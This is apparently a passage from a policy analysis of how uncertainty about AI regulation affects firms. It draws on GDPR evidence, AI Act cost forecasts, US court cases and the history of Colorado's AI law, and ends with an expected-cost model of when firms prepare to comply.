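Most of these tools reduce one uncertainty by increasing another. A capability trigger, for example, can remain useful as AI changes, but it gives developers little notice. The better tradeoff depends on how far ahead companies have to commit money. A developer planning a year-long training run is especially concerned with whether and when a rule will apply, while a company that updates its chatbot every few weeks can tolerate a changing date if the instructions are clear.

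### Uncertainty and investment

Companies have a reason to postpone investments they cannot undo when they expect to learn more soon. *Political Uncertainty and Corporate Investment Cycles* (Julio and Yook, 2012) tested this with data from 48 countries between 1980 and 2005. It found that companies invested 4.8% less on average in election years than in other years, after controlling for growth opportunities and economic conditions. Constitutions fix the dates of many elections, so a weak economy is less likely to explain both the uncertainty and the fall in investment.

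The result supports the general idea but gives little indication of how large the effect is for AI rules. An election can change taxes, trade and much else, and the uncertainty mostly ends on a known day, whereas a dispute about AI rules covers less but may last for years. The largest AI companies multiplied their spending on data centres between 2023 and 2025, while nearly all the laws in question were unsettled, so any deterrent effect on these companies must have been small compared with their other reasons to invest.

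### Venture capital after the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, provides closer evidence. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and applied it from 25 May 2018, with broad principles that no court had yet interpreted. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses deals from 2014 to 2019 to compare the change in investment in EU start-ups with the change in investment in American ones. This difference-in-differences design removes trends that affected both markets equally.

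After the GDPR began to apply, the monthly number of EU deals led by US investors fell by 20.63% relative to US ventures, and the amounts fell by 13.15%. For deals by EU investors, the falls were 12.98% and 4.50%, neither statistically significant. New and data-related companies lost the most. Deals that combined EU and US investors became about 37% more likely, mainly because Americans joined deals led by Europeans. One would expect this if foreign investors found the law hard to judge and wanted a local partner who understood it.

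But higher compliance costs would also have reduced investment, and the comparison includes the effect of any other difference between the two markets in 2018, such as the American corporate tax cut that took effect that January. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, found considerably smaller effects between the regulation's adoption and its application than afterwards. If uncertainty about a coming rule had been the main deterrent, investors should have pulled back during those two years. Perhaps they hadn't yet noticed the uncertainty. Many large platforms announced how they would comply only around the start date, and smaller companies depended on those decisions.

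These findings probably apply fairly well to start-ups that build products on AI models, especially those with foreign investors. They apply much less well to rules for frontier developers. The GDPR covers almost any company with European customers, while a rule with a high compute threshold covers very few companies, some of which are among the richest in the world.

### Apps that disappeared

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. When the GDPR took effect, more than a third of the available apps left the store, and the entry of new apps then fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that became successful also fell, by more than 40%, according to the NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*. Developers can't easily tell which app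 will succeed, so when fewer try, users lose some good ones. Using an economic model of the market, Janßen and colleagues estimated that in the long run consumers would lose 32% of the value they got from apps. That figure leaves out what consumers gain from better privacy. Apps did become less intrusive, though this partly continued an earlier trend.

The study's main weakness is the lack of a comparison group. The GDPR applies to developers anywhere who handle Europeans' data, so few unaffected apps were available for comparison. In August 2018, Google also began requiring new apps to meet a more recent technical standard, which may explain part of the fall in the number of new apps.

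Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers, and their survey comes closest to separating the effect of uncertainty from the ordinary burden of compliance. When asked about the challenges of compliance, 85% named administrative burdens, 48% additional costs and 36% a lack of knowledge about the law's details. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. One developer had withdrawn several small apps partly because of the "uncertain as well as non-transparent legal situation". Uncertainty clearly mattered, but more developers named administrative burdens. The survey did not include developers who had left the business.

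A hobbyist loses little by abandoning an app with forty users, but a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars training a model will hire lawyers rather than abandon it. The study therefore gives more reason to worry about the EU's high-risk rules, which can apply to small software companies, than about its rules for the most advanced models.

Firm size also matters because much of the cost of understanding a law is the same for every firm. Frazier cites estimates that Fortune 500 companies each spent about $16 million on GDPR compliance and medium-sized businesses about $3 million. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, $16 million is 0.16% of that revenue, while $3 million is 3% for a company with $100 million. The law can also push customers towards large suppliers. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that websites used 15%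 fewer outside technology vendors for EU visitors a week after the GDPR began to apply. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors, which made the vendor market 17% more concentrated. Janßen and colleagues note that the reduction in vendor use was temporary. SB 53's revenue threshold avoids much of this problem.

### Forecasts for the AI Act

The AI Act's high-risk duties have not begun, so the figures for their cost are forecasts, and they vary widely. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment put the maximum cost to a company at €10,000, according to a European Union briefing. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed much of the proposal, put it at up to €400,000 for a small or medium-sized company with one high-risk system. Most of the difference comes from the quality management system that the Act requires, which could cost as much as €330,000 to set up and about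 €71,000 a year to maintain. A maker of medical devices already has a similar system, but a start-up selling recruitment software probably doesn't.

In 2025 the Commission's staff acknowledged that several of the original estimates could be too low. The fortyfold range of estimates roughly indicates how little anyone knew about what the duties would require, but it doesn't show what companies will pay. Even the high figure would be trivial for a frontier developer.

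The Commission estimated that its Omnibus proposal could save companies up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. More than half of that, €222.75 million, would come from no longer requiring companies to ensure "AI literacy" among their staff. This saving is larger than even the highest estimate for postponing the high-risk rules. A loosely defined duty can evidently cost more than a demanding one if it applies to far more companies.

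### Products withheld from Europe

Opponents of the AI Act often point to AI products that reached Europeans late or not at all. The best-known cases from 2023 to 2025 mostly involved other laws.

| Product | What happened | Main legal issue |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in spring 2023 | GDPR |
| Google's Bard | Reached the EU in July 2023, two months after its wide international launch | GDPR |
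| Meta AI | Postponed in June 2024, launched with fewer features in March 2025 | GDPR |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Reached the EU in spring 2025, about five months after the US | Digital Markets Act |
| Meta's image-reading Llama models | Not licensed to developers based in the EU from September 2024 | Mainly GDPR |

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025, so they cannot have directly caused these delays. Meta may still have had them in mind in 2024, when it blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Ordinary product work also contributed. The update that brought Apple Intelligence to European iPhones was the first to support French, German, Italian and Spanish. A company fighting a law also has an incentive to blame it for delays it didn't cause.

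These delays were still real, though Europeans got something in return for some of them. OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy with clearer privacy information and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. An old law can also become uncertain again. The GDPR had applied for five years when Italy's regulator acted, but it was unclear how its rules on consent fitted a model trained on much of the internet. In December 2024 the EU's data protection authorities published an opinion on the question, and Meta cited the opinion when it resumed training on Europeans' public posts the following spring. This guidance on how the existing law applied to AI was more useful to Meta than the absence of an AI-specific rule.

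### What it costs to have no rule

Without an AI law, judges have to apply older laws to AI, and companies may wait years for an answer. American copyright law does not specify whether a developer may train a model on books without permission. In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on this within days of each other. One ruled for Anthropic and thought such training was clearly fair use, while the other ruled for Meta but thought it would be illegal in many circumstances. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion over books it had downloaded from pirate sites. That payment was mostly for the piracy, which was risky under any reading of the law. Other developers still could not tell from the two rulings whether the training itself was legal.

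Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023 after more than a hundred job rejections, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Employment law deals mainly with employers, so the court first had to decide whether a software vendor could be liable. In 2024 it allowed Mobley to argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, and in 2025 it let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period. A company facing that many possible claims might well prefer a statute. Colorado's new law sets out how courts should divide fault between the developer and the user of a hiring tool, an issue that lawsuits would otherwise have to settle.

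When Congress does not legislate, states write different laws. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares California's and Colorado's rules on automated decisions, which both apply from 1 January 2027. California covers software only if it substantially replaces human judgment, and exempts companies below certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in revenue. Colorado has no exemption for small companies, and also covers software that assists a decision if it materially influences the outcome. If a recruiter working in both states studies each score and has real authority to reject it, Colorado's rules may apply when California's do not. If both apply, the employer must provide a detailed notice before the decision for California and a detailed explanation after a rejection for Colorado. One federal rule would be cheaper for companies, but the proposals to displace state laws would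 also remove protections that Congress might not replace.

The people affected by a decision also bear costs. In 2021 Mary Louis, a tenant in Massachusetts, applied for a flat with references showing she had paid her rent on time for sixteen years. The landlord turned her down because of a score from SafeRent, a screening company, and told her it did not accept appeals. She and others sued under existing housing and consumer law, and SafeRent settled for more than $2.2 million in 2024, three years after Louis needed the flat. Under a rule like Colorado's, she would have been entitled to an explanation within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, a review by a person who could change the decision.

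Economists can use commercial databases to measure declines in deals and apps. No database lists everyone a program has wrongly refused a flat or a job, because many of them never learn that a program was involved. Comparisons therefore tend to have good numbers for the lost deals and apps and anecdotes for the wrongful refusals, but the lack of data is no reason to treat the harm from those refusals as zero.

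A rule lowers these costs only if it is reasonably clear. The European Union briefing cites researchers led by Karin Väyrynen, who argue that the AI Act gives companies enough legal clarity to innovate with more confidence. That is plausible once the rules and standards are finished, but most of the standards for high-risk systems do not exist yet.

### Colorado's 2024 AI Act

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the US and then replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 "with reservations" and urged people to "fine tune the provisions" before it took effect (Bloomberg Government, *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes*, 2024). The law was due to start on 1 February 2026 and would have required companies to take care to prevent discrimination by AI used in decisions on jobs, loans, housing and similar matters,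 and to assess and disclose that use.

Legislators tried to amend the law in the spring of 2025 and failed. Polis put it on the agenda again that August, in a special session he had called mainly to close a $750 million budget gap. Simon, in *Colorado's AI Act*, counted four competing bills and more than 150 lobbyists. Negotiators reached a tentative deal on a Sunday, but it collapsed the next day over how liable AI developers and users should be for discrimination, according to KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers abandon special session effort to tweak AI law* (2025). The sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, then cut his bill down to a delay of the law's start date to 30 June 2026. Brianna Titone, another sponsor, took her name off the bill because she did not want to support "kicking the can down the road". The president of the state's technology association said the extra time would allow "practical solutions".

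On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law, arguing among other things that it violated free speech and was unconstitutionally vague (HR Dive (2026)). The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the suit two weeks later. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), the motion was the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law under President Trump's executive order of December 2025. On 27 April a magistrate judge suspended enforcement at the joint request of xAI and the state.

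After two years of failed talks, Rodriguez introduced a replacement for the 2024 law on 1 May. The House passed it 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The approaching start date and the lawsuit had probably made everyone more willing to compromise, so the unpopular 2024 law may have been useful as a threat.

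Colorado's replacement law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and the impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). Companies that use automated tools must instead notify people, explain adverse decisions, keep records for three years and let people correct wrong data. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation, where that is possible, before taking it to court.

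Companies still don't know everything they will have to do, because the attorney general has until 1 January 2027, the day the duties begin, to adopt detailed rules. A draft of 6 October went to a public hearing on 26 October. Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the duties, and complained that the state had published no estimate of compliance costs. The privacy group EPIC and two consumer organisations wanted stronger rules. California's experience suggests that such deadlines slip, since its privacy agency fell behind on a similar set of rules and a court delayed their enforcement. The xAI suit could also postpone the start, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

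The narrower law may protect more people than a broader one that never applied. But if the narrower law starts on time, Coloradans will have waited eleven months past the start date set in the 2024 law. A company that wrote its impact assessments early may still find them useful in a discrimination case, but the state no longer requires them.

### A firm's choice

Suppose complying now costs a firm 10 units. If the firm waits and the rule applies on time, a rushed retrofit costs 25. If the legislature rewrites the rule first, assume the early work becomes useless and a firm that waited pays nothing.

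| | Rule applies on time | Legislature rewrites it first |
|---|---|---|
| Firm prepared early | 10 | 10 |
| Firm waited | 25 | 0 |

Let *q* be the probability that the rule applies on time. Preparing costs 10 whatever happens, and waiting costs 25*q* on average, so the firm should prepare only if *q* is above 10/25, or 0.4.

At *q* = 0.8, waiting has an expected cost of 20, so the firm prepares. Then legislators discuss postponement and *q* falls to 0.3. The expected cost of waiting drops to 7.5, so firms that have not started preparing now wait. If the legislature rewrites the rule, the firm that prepared has lost 10 compared with a competitor that ignored the law, even though preparing was sensible at the time. Both firms will therefore assume a lower *q* next time.

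Firms' expectations can also be self-fulfilling. If most firms are ready on the start date, a legislature has little reason to postpone, so *q* might be 0.8 and preparing is the right choice. If hardly any are ready, postponing looks like the only practical option, so *q* might be 0.3 and waiting is the right choice. Colorado's governor asked for changes on the day he signed the law, which gave firms an early reason to expect that preparing would not be worthwhile.

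A delay does much less damage if the rule's content stays the same. Suppose there is an even chance that a postponed rule later applies unchanged, and that a firm that waited can then comply for 10 without rushing. The expected cost of waiting is then 25*q* + 0.5 × 10 × (1 − *q*), or 5 + 20*q*. The firm should prepare once *q* exceeds 0.25, so it would keep preparing even if *q* fell to 0.3. If a postponed rule is certain to apply unchanged, waiting never costs less, apart from the benefit of paying later. A legislature that needs more time should therefore change only the date if it can, or promise that firms that met the original duties will count as compliant with the revised ones for a couple of years.

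Leniency towards late firms has the opposite effect. If a cure period like Colorado's reduced the cost of a late retrofit from 25 to 15, firms would prepare only when *q* was above about 0.67. The cure period would protect companies that made honest mistakes, but it would also make waiting cheaper for companies that never intended to be ready.
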